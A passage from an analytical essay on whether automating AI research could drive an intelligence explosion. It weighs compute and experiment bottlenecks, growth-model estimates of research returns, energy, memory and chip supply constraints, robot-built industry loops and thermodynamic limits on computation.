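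Another reply is that the implied ceilings are too low to believe. Davidson finds it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, because they could stop failing experiments early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. He bases this on his own reasoning and on conversations with researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling. Later evidence partly supports the sceptic. Anthropic's staff told METR that they were about 12 times as productive with AI, while METR found that progress had only doubled. Treating this as a 12-fold increase in labour on unchanged compute, with equal weights, gives an elasticity of about 0.55 and a ceiling on the speed-up of little more than twofold. That calculation assumes the self-reported number is accurate, and the bottleneck may have been human code review rather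 than compute.

Davidson also argues that AI can improve by routes that need few large experiments, such as better prompts, better training data and better scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. If one route gets stuck, researchers can take another. The difficulty is that some routes have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a low-level program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, so that no amount of ingenuity can more than double its speed. They also describe a model in which the costs of two necessary processes add up:

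1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If the two start equal and AI makes the second infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect AI to produce "growth spurts", in which progress is rapid on the parts that AI is good at and then stalls on the rest.

### Whether experiments would get cheaper

The most important reply to the bottleneck argument is that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips is fixed, because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a laboratory doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs to research then grow together, and in the formula above, doubling E and L doubles F whatever the elasticity.

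The reply works only if experiments on small or weak models can guide the development of large ones. If researchers have to test their ideas close to the frontier, better algorithms don't let them run more tests, because companies tend to use any gain in efficiency to make the frontier models more capable. A laboratory that keeps a tenth of its chips for experiments can run only one experiment at a time at a tenth of full scale, however good its software.

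Davidson has two answers. The first is that researchers can extrapolate from small models to large ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its compute. This is encouraging, but it is easier to predict how a known design will perform at a larger size than whether a new design will still be better there. The second answer is that, over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good point against a strict bottleneck, but the number of researchers was also growing quickly, which may have hidden a slowdown.

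Other evidence suggests that algorithmic progress depends heavily on scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A team led by Hans Gundlach retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. The team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that this leaves only about a 2.6-fold gain that would apply at any scale.

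If most improvements help only large models, fixed training compute could become a separate bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With training compute at 10, raising efficiency from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 then has no effect until the company gets more chips. They also caution that companies were buying more compute every year and so had little reason to look for methods that didn't suit large models. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for such methods and might find more than the historical record suggests.

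Davidson concluded that the elasticity for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put any ceiling on research speed at 32 times the present speed or higher. He thought a bottleneck this weak would make little difference early on, while AI labour was between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution. But the difference is already about threefold at 1,000 times the labour, where the formula gives about 10 times the output at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1. At 100,000 times the labour, it gives 20 times the output at 0.83 and 316 times at 1.

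Overall, he estimated a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. He called his numbers very tentative, and I see no later evidence that would narrow the range much.

### When research feeds on itself

A ceiling on research speed is only half of the question. Progress could also slow because ideas get harder to find, even with no shortage of experiments. The standard way to model this comes from Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is:

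improvement in A per year = θ × L^λ × A^φ

A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make only ten times as much progress. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones, and a value below 1 means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

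growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(φ−1)

If the number of human researchers is fixed and φ is below 1, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, which is why steady progress there has required more and more researchers.

AI changes this because its labour equals compute times efficiency, C × A. Substituting that for L gives:

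growth rate of A = θ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ−1)

With C fixed, growth speeds up if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows down if it is less. Suppose λ is 0.8. If φ is 0.4, the exponent on A is 0.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 13% less time than the one before. If φ is 0, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling takes about 15% longer.

This version leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu included them and found that the condition depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the two are substitutes, growth still accelerates when λ + φ exceeds 1. If they are complements and the supply of experiments is fixed, extra AI labour soon stops mattering, and growth accelerates only if φ itself exceeds 1. Whitfill and Wu consider φ > 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed team of humans could then produce an explosion without AI. But if the compute needed per experiment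 falls as fast as the compute needed for AI labour, both inputs grow with A and the condition returns to λ + φ > 1, even for complements.

In the Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Davidson express the same condition using a single value, r. Here r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and it equals λ ÷ (1 − φ) in the notation above. Growth accelerates if r is greater than 1.

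In their example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the second the number of AIs grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

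Estimates of r compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Epoch AI's central estimates included 0.8 for computer chess, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve one kind of logic problem. Eth and Davidson raised the range to between 1 and 4 to include improvements these figures miss, such as new capabilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the historical progress happened while hardware was growing. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range includes values at which progress would fizzle out as well as values at which it would explode.

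Even if self-improvement eventually fizzled out, it could be fast at first. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in roughly 300 days before slowing further. If r were 3, the fifth doubling would take less than five days. These figures ignore the time needed to train each new model, which sets a minimum length for each round.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough now

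Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency

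Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities exceeds 1. For the first, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. For the third, they use the historical relationship between compute and capability, which gives 6.5, meaning that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. There is almost no evidence on the second, so they calculate that it would have to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate.

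If each point increased research effort by about 15%, the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the next doubling on schedule. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The best available comparison falls short of this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure is probably lower, because the staff likely overestimated and their labour is only one input to research.

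However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be increasing. Anthropic's staff later gave METR a figure of 12-fold, and a rise from fourfold to 12-fold would exceed the threshold unless capability had grown by more than about seven ECI points in the meantime. Both figures are self-reported and come from different surveys, so this check is very rough.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts every kind of software improvement. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run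 coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The conclusion that progress is not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends on a growth rate for which published estimates differ.

An acceleration could also be limited to narrow abilities. AI might quickly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as fast at work that is harder to judge. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than an acceleration in all abilities.

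### Why capability and efficiency both matter

Most of these models treat many weak researchers as equal to a few strong ones. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model therefore divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of compute.

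On a fixed stock of chips, progress accelerates by itself only if AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both improve fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit research output. With the elasticity of 0.61 between tasks that Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise output to only about six times what the humans could produce alone. If AI learns to do more tasks but doesn't need less compute to run, the company has to spread the same compute over more work.

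He expresses each condition as a return that has to exceed 1. The return for efficiency is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. He puts these at continuous annual rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so the return is 1.07.

The return for capability is harder to estimate because there is no public list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model succeeds at 50% of the time. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the work it previously couldn't do. He attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to extra compute, which gives a return of 3.45.

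Both returns are above 1, but their 95% intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the plausible ranges and checked each against the two conditions.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates by itself | 49% |
| Only capability grows fast enough | 37% |
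| Only efficiency grows fast enough | 7% |
| Neither grows fast enough | 7% |

He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, and that result is less sensitive to the exact threshold. The result still assumes that METR's test tasks resemble AI research. If real research contains more very long tasks than the tests do, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less of it.

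The model also leaves out the bottleneck described at the start of this discussion. It includes compute only as a means of running AI researchers, with no limit on experiments or on training new models. Adding either limit could only make acceleration harder. However, the model does not separately account for AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make acceleration easier.

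Tadepalli's result is also compatible with the finding that feedback is too weak today. He asks where growth would eventually lead if recent trends continued, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is at one moment. The feedback could be too weak now and become strong enough once AI can do a larger share of the work.

### The case for slower, steadier progress

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, doubts that any of this will produce an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that AI is becoming central to its own development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

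Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best human researchers make many ideas work together. Much of the difficulty of finishing a model is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging its other abilities. Lambert remembers the excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, a set of methods for designing models automatically, which never changed his work. The comparison is a useful warning about hype, but today's agents already do far more than AutoML did.

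He also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. This limit would matter less if AI systems assigned the tasks, but copies of similar models would still tend to produce similar ideas, as Lambert also points out. This duplication lowers λ in the Jones equation. Historical estimates of r reflect the duplication among human researchers, who differ from one another much more than copies of a model do, so those estimates may be too high for AI.

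Finally, people decide who gets the chips. Lambert thinks companies may let agents run small optimisations costing less than $1 million a day, but he doubts they would give AI billions of dollars of compute to experiment with alone. This is a prediction about companies' behaviour, which competition could change.

Lambert gives no equations, but his forecast corresponds to an r of 0.5 in the models, if duplicated effort is ignored. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the last, so growth is linear. An r of 0.5 is the bottom of the range that Eth and Davidson considered plausible with fixed hardware. Lambert's forecast concerns the progress people will notice, which may not follow algorithmic efficiency exactly, but it is much closer to their pessimistic case than the difference in tone suggests.

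### The measurement that would help most

In these models, automating research is not enough for an explosion. Each round of improvement also has to add more research capacity than the next round needs. Their estimates of the return on research effort are close to the dividing line: about 1 for Cunningham and colleagues, 1.07 for Tadepalli's efficiency condition, and 0.5 to 2 for Eth and Davidson. Small errors in the data can therefore change the answer. All the estimates rely on data from years when the supply of chips was growing, so they don't directly measure how much research would achieve without new hardware.

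The most useful number to know would be the rate at which AI gets cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions hold, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of his simulations where this rate was slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it was fastest. The estimates of the rate that he combined range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

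That number would still not show whether experiments are a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they propose using AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

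Doubling the staff may not reveal much. With equal weights and fixed compute, twice the labour raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and a noisy experiment could easily miss that difference. With ten times the labour, output rises to 1.8 times its starting level at the lower elasticity and 4.3 times at the higher one. A laboratory can't easily hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it can run ten times as many agents. It would need to repeat the trial with models of several sizes to find out whether lessons from small experiments hold for large ones.

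## Whether energy and chip production would hold growth back

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. That is about 3.3-fold growth a year, and five more years at that rate would multiply the stock about 380-fold. Whether a self-improving AI could sustain this growth depends on how quickly people, and eventually machines, can build the necessary factories and power plants.

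### What has to be built

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits onto silicon with machines that only a few companies make. Other plants make memory chips and package them with the logic chips. The finished chips go into a data centre, which has cooling, transformers and backup power and draws electricity from the grid or its own generators. Investors have to pay for most of this well before it earns anything.

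Published building times are rough. In the table below, the times for AI models, chips and factories come from Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The times for data centres, power plants and power lines come from Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, and the time for grid connections comes from Portfolio's *Nagy pofonba szaladhat bele az AI-szektor* (2026).

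| What has to grow | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A new AI model, for comparison | About 3 months of training |
| Better chips from existing factories | Many months |
| A new chip factory | Years |
| A very large data centre, with its cooling | Roughly 1 to 5 years |
| A solar or wind farm | 1 to 5 years |
| New transmission lines | 3 to 5 times as long as a solar or wind farm |
| A connection to the grid | Years in many regions |

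Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there at the end of 2024.

Builders can work on all of these at once, so the slowest project determines when the new capacity can be used. A data centre that takes two years to build will stand idle for six more years if its power line takes eight.

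### Electricity use in late 2026

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, a total given in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Their share is growing. Data-centre electricity use grew 17% in 2025, and use by AI-focused centres grew 50%, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

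The International Energy Agency (IEA) published its yearly *World Energy Outlook* in November 2026. Its main projection, which follows governments' stated policies, has data centres using 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. That is an average of 114 gigawatts. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives the IEA's forecast of world electricity demand in 2030 as 33,600 TWh, so data centres would use about 3% of the total and account for about a tenth of the growth in demand since 2025. Electric vehicles, industry and air conditioning also add to demand.

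Data centres worldwide now have a capacity of 120 gigawatts, and the IEA expects another 120 by the end of the decade, with about three quarters of the addition for AI. Average use is much lower, because servers seldom all run at full power. OpenAI's hardware at the end of 2025 drew about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, an extra 90 gigawatts for AI could run about 80 million H100-equivalents, almost 50 times what OpenAI had. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the gain in compute should be larger.

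The biggest sites have grown much faster than the total. The IEA tracked 93 data centres designed for AI by satellite, and their capacity rose from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. They should reach about 50 gigawatts when complete. The largest AI data centre in operation, Elon Musk's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's ranking of September 2026.

Growth like that can't last long. If those 93 sites and their successors kept growing tenfold every two years, their capacity would reach 170 gigawatts in 2028 and 1,700 in 2030, which is over 40% of the average power that the IEA expects the world to use that year.

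### Whether power, memory or money runs out first

Tom's Hardware calls the power grid the real bottleneck. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, developers have planned more data-centre capacity than the local grid can supply at its peak. Infobae reports that projects totalling over 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections worldwide, and that annual grid spending, now $400 billion, would have to rise by about half to meet demand in 2030.

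The queue exaggerates the shortage because it includes power plants and batteries as well as large consumers, and because some of the projects will never be built. Portfolio reports that governments have introduced rules that favour the more credible requests, which suggests that many of the others are speculative. Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, also expects the world to add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 in the last ten. Much of this will be solar and wind power, which on average produces well below its rated capacity. Even so, there should be far more new electricity than data centres can use, and the shortage is mostly of power lines in particular places.

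Companies can generate their own power instead of relying on the grid. In August 2026 developers were planning about 180 gigawatts of gas-fired plants for data centres in the United States, 11 in Canada and 4 elsewhere, according to Portfolio. The 180 gigawatts alone exceed the IEA's forecast for the growth of all data centres by 2030. Late deliveries of gas turbines will delay much of this capacity. Some operators have resorted to jet engines, but turbine blades for those are also in short supply, according to Tom's Hardware.

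Electricity makes up only about 7% of the price of renting a data centre, so companies can afford expensive ways of getting it. Growth is therefore limited much more by how soon turbines and transformers can be delivered than by the price of power.

Memory has no such expensive substitute. A company can't make high-bandwidth memory on its own premises, and the established suppliers have effectively sold out. The IEA also lists memory chips and advanced packaging among the bottlenecks, along with power equipment. It expects these shortages to last for years and has lowered its forecast of electricity use because of them. If the IEA is right, a lack of chips is limiting electricity demand in some places, while other places have chips they can't yet power.

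Whether a lack of money would hold growth back is harder to judge. Investment in data centres reached $565 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects another $4 trillion by 2030, including chips and energy equipment. Cunningham and colleagues list capital, the growth of the wider economy and power as things that could slow the growth of compute.

A crude calculation, dividing $4 trillion by 120 gigawatts, gives a cost of about $33 billion per gigawatt. If a gigawatt rents for $13 billion a year, an unsourced figure from the Dwarkesh Podcast, it earns back that cost in about two and a half years, not counting electricity, staff and replacement chips. At that price the industry could finance rapid growth from its own income. But rents may fall as supply grows, and some investors are already nervous. Asianet Newsable reports that a fund holding AI infrastructure companies had lost more than 43% of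 its value since the start of 2026.

Memory chips and chip packaging look like the tightest limits for the next year or two, because only new production lines can increase their supply. Grid connections may matter more after that, since transmission lines take the longest to build. A fall in AI revenue could make money the tightest limit at any point, and much more suddenly than the other two.

### Data centres in orbit

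Some companies hope to avoid the grid by putting data centres in space. In a suitable orbit the Sun shines almost all the time, and a data centre there needs no building permit or power line. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres.

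Building a site in orbit on the scale of the largest ones on the ground would be a daunting engineering task. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a quarter of it would have to cover about 3 square kilometres to supply one gigawatt. With no air to carry heat away, the site would have to radiate all of that gigawatt into space. Flat radiators at 27°C, emitting from both sides, would need more than another square kilometre.

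Orbital data centres would also not ease the shortage of memory and packaging, because they use the same chips, and they would require a larger supply of rockets. They might help a company that has more chips than it can power, if launches become cheap enough, but they seem unlikely to provide a large share of the world's compute within the next few years.

### Machines that build chips and power plants

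The discussion so far assumes that people do the building. Besides the software loop, Forethought describes two feedback loops in which AI would take over supplying its own hardware.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI to do further chip research. The loop needs no new factories. It also eases the shortage of power, because chips that perform twice as many operations per joule double a data centre's compute on the same electricity. But the gain comes only as fast as factories can adopt the new designs and replace the old chips.

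In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the physical work as well. They mine the materials and build and run the factories, and some of the new chips run AI that designs and controls more robots. The same machines could build solar farms and transmission lines.

Forethought gives rough odds that each loop, once fully automated, would be strong enough by itself for progress to keep accelerating.

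| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building new factories | About 80% |

Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at about 90% when all three run together. The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because the test, as with software, is whether doubling the inputs more than doubles the output, however long that takes. A second factory is no harder to build than the first, unlike a second software improvement, so twice as many robots can build twice as many factories. If the robots also improve their own design even slightly, output more than doubles.

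The odds for chip technology are based on past returns to research. Each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to about five doublings in the number of operations a dollar buys. Doubling only the thinking would produce a smaller gain, because some of those inputs were laboratories and equipment, and the gain will also shrink as chips approach physical limits. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of only 1.2 doublings, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

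The 80% probability for chip production is less well supported. The argument that twice the robots do twice the work leaves out natural resources, which might take more and more labour to extract. Forethought replies that innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past. That is broadly true, but past innovation had decades to find new deposits and substitutes. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which gives the same probability, describes its explanations as qualitative. The estimate also does not account for regulation and conflict.

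Forethought itself expects chip production to be the last of the three to be automated. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. In chip making, experienced engineers pass much of the knowledge to newer ones at companies that don't build AI, so there is little to train a model on. Robotics has also advanced slowly compared with other areas of AI. Anthropic's measurements of how much of its research Claude leads can't be used to predict when robots will be able to do physical work such as installing an electrical transformer.

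### Energy that reproduces itself

A solar panel shows how such a loop might grow. Let T be the time that the panel needs to generate as much energy as its manufacture used, called the energy payback time. If N panels put all their output into making more panels, they pay for N/T new ones each year:

dN/dt = N/T, so N(t) = N₀ × e^(t/T)

The number of panels therefore doubles in T × ln 2, or about 0.7 T, where T is the payback time. If T is one year, a round figure close to common estimates for modern panels, capacity would double every 8.3 months and grow 22,000-fold in ten years.

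This leaves out the time between spending the energy and switching on the panel. Suppose that delay is D. The panels that can generate energy today are the ones whose manufacture began at least D years ago, so if N now counts the panels started, growth follows:

dN/dt = N(t − D)/T

Growth is still exponential, but at a slower rate r, which satisfies r × e^(rD) = 1/T. The delay makes a large difference.

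| Energy payback time | Delay before a panel starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | None | 8.3 months |
| 1 year | 1 year | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 3 years | 2.0 years |
| 0.1 years | None | 25 days |
| 0.1 years | 3 years | 10 months |

If factories and solar farms could be built without delay, a tenfold cut in the energy needed to make a panel would speed up growth tenfold. With a three-year delay, the same cut would speed it up only about 2.4-fold. An AI that invented a much better panel would therefore gain less from it unless it also found a way to build factories and solar farms faster.

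People also want electricity for other purposes, so not all of the panels' output can go into making new panels. If only a tenth does, the doubling time with no delay rises from 8.3 months to about seven years.

Energy is also a small part of what a panel costs. A solar farm might cost $1 per watt to build, run at an average of 20% of its capacity and sell electricity for 4 cents a kilowatt-hour (round figures for illustration). Each watt would generate 1.75 kilowatt-hours a year and earn 7 cents, so the farm would take 14 years to earn back its construction cost, even though it might take only one year to generate the energy used to build it. If the owner reinvested all the income, capacity would double in about ten years.

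The difference between one year and 14 comes from the cost of everything other than energy: the glass, metal and silicon, the factory and its machines, the installers, the land, the lawyers and the interest on the loan. Robots could in principle do most of the labour, including the labour that goes into materials and machines. The landowner would still charge rent, and planning approval might still take two years. How close a robot economy could get to the one-year figure depends on how much of the cost comes from labour anywhere in the supply chain, rather than from things that are scarce for other reasons.

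### Output that pays for more compute

AI can also get more hardware without building any of it. If AI helps companies across the economy produce more, some of the extra income can pay for more chips, which run more AI. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) models this economic loop together with the research loops. It treats the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips help software research, and better software helps chip design.

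Their question is whether all the loops together are strong enough to overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. A simple equation, of the kind that economists used for this before, shows why the answer matters so much:

growth in K per year = g × K^η

K is the stock of AI and everything that helps to produce it, starting at 1, and g is the initial growth rate. As in the software models, growth accelerates if the exponent η is above 1. K then becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (g × (η − 1)) years, which economists call a singularity. With initial growth of 10% a year, this takes ten years if η is 2, but 100 years if η is 1.1. As Davidson and colleagues also point out, an economy can therefore be "explosive" in the technical sense but show little sign of it for decades.

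In their model, whether growth is explosive depends on the share of income that now goes to labour, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. Using published estimates for the first two, they find that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would make growth explosive, and automating 8% would double long-run growth. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has had high returns.

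In their best-known simulation, AI automates all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the result means that growth would keep accelerating until it reached some limit that the model leaves out.

The 13% threshold and the six-year result both depend on the assumption that AI tasks and human tasks have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under this assumption, more AI labour always raises output, even if people still do most of the tasks. Suppose AI does 5% of the tasks in a business and AI labour increases a thousandfold. With an elasticity of 1, output rises by a factor of 1,000^0.05, or about 41%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by about 5%, and no further increase in AI labour could add much more.

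The economists Jones and Tonetti argued in 2026 that bottlenecks of this kind would make growth from AI trail off. Davidson and colleagues agree that the bottlenecks are important, but answer that growth could still be explosive if AI took over new tasks so quickly that the remaining human tasks kept shrinking before they could hold growth back. Their reply is mathematically sound, but it depends on how fast AI will learn physical work, which their model does not predict.

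The 5% is also a bigger assumption than it sounds, because it applies to every other sector, including mining, construction and chip manufacturing, and requires AI to do those tasks without people.

Building compute takes time as well as money, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that physical constraints will affect whether and how fast their mechanisms operate. With more income, AI companies could offer more for memory and turbines, but suppliers with full order books would still need years to expand, and in the meantime much of the money would go into higher prices. The economic loop is a good reason to think that capital won't limit AI for long if AI is productive, but a much weaker reason to expect a singularity in six years.

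### How fast industry could grow

The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, so it takes over 20 years to double. At ten times that rate, it would double in less than three years. Supporters of rapid growth think automated industry could grow at least that fast, because human labour is the main limit on construction today and AI could provide as much labour as its chips and robots allowed.

Some evidence supports the view that energy and chip production would not hold growth back. Builders increased the capacity of the largest AI sites tenfold in two years, using human workers and a supply chain that nobody had designed for the purpose. High prices also encourage substitutes, such as jet engines and onsite batteries. Manufacturers could recycle more of their metals and replace the scarcest, as chemists replaced natural rubber with synthetic rubber. Countries could also choose to build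 faster. Forethought expects that China and the Gulf states would be more heavily involved if growth depended on chip production, because of their industrial base and looser regulation.

The objection is that a few slow steps can hold up the rest. Imagine a chip factory that takes one year to get its permits and three years to build. If robots build ten times as fast, construction takes less than four months, but the whole project still takes about 16. To get permits faster, the AI's owners would have to persuade governments to change the rules. Tom's Hardware reports that residents near data centres already oppose them, blaming them for higher electricity bills, and mentions moratoriums as a possible cause of delay. The factory also needs lithography machines, so the makers of those machines and their suppliers of precision parts would have to expand too.

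Early growth in AI has also been unusually easy to supply, because data centres could take a larger share of the chips, turbines and electricians that already existed. Once AI companies use most of the world's supply of an input, their use of it can grow only as fast as its production. They have already reached that point with advanced memory and chip packaging, but are far from it with electricity.

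How fast growth could become therefore depends on whether AI and robots can automate the whole chain, from mines to finished data centres, or only most of it. Nobody has automated a whole chip supply chain, or built a factory that can produce another factory without people, so there is little evidence to extrapolate from. In two of the three scenarios that Forethought finds fairly plausible, hardware holds growth back. In one, software gains fade early, and growth based on all three loops starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024, then speeds up until each doubling takes months or less. In the other, software alone quickly raises effective compute about a thousandfold, and progress then slows until hardware catches up.

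Energy and chip production would probably slow a self-improving AI in either case, especially in the first several years, when it would still depend on human builders and have to wait for them to fill existing orders. The shortages of 2026 give no reason to think that energy or chip production would stop it, since more factories and power lines would relieve all of those shortages. Even if automated industry doubled only every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years.

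## How far and how fast growth could go before physics stops it

Building more can end a shortage, but it can't overcome a physical limit. Physics limits both how far a self-improving AI could grow and how fast. These limits are separate, so growth could be very fast and soon hit a low ceiling, or it could take centuries to approach a high one.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the most detailed public estimate of how far growth could go. It sets aside regulation and other human obstacles, and expresses the growth still possible in effective compute in factors of ten.

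| Source of growth | Factors of ten still available | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9 to 15) | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy captured on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| More chips, with all the energy the Sun emits | 9 more | 32 |

Forethought calls this a rough research note and has less confidence in it than in its other work. The chip figure has the firmest basis because it comes from thermodynamics.

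### Landauer's limit

A chip turns almost all of its electricity into heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that some of this heat is unavoidable, because erasing one bit of information (a single 0 or 1) must release at least this much energy:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 kelvins (27°C), Landauer's limit is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the figure in *Dissipative Learning* (2026). One joule is therefore enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.

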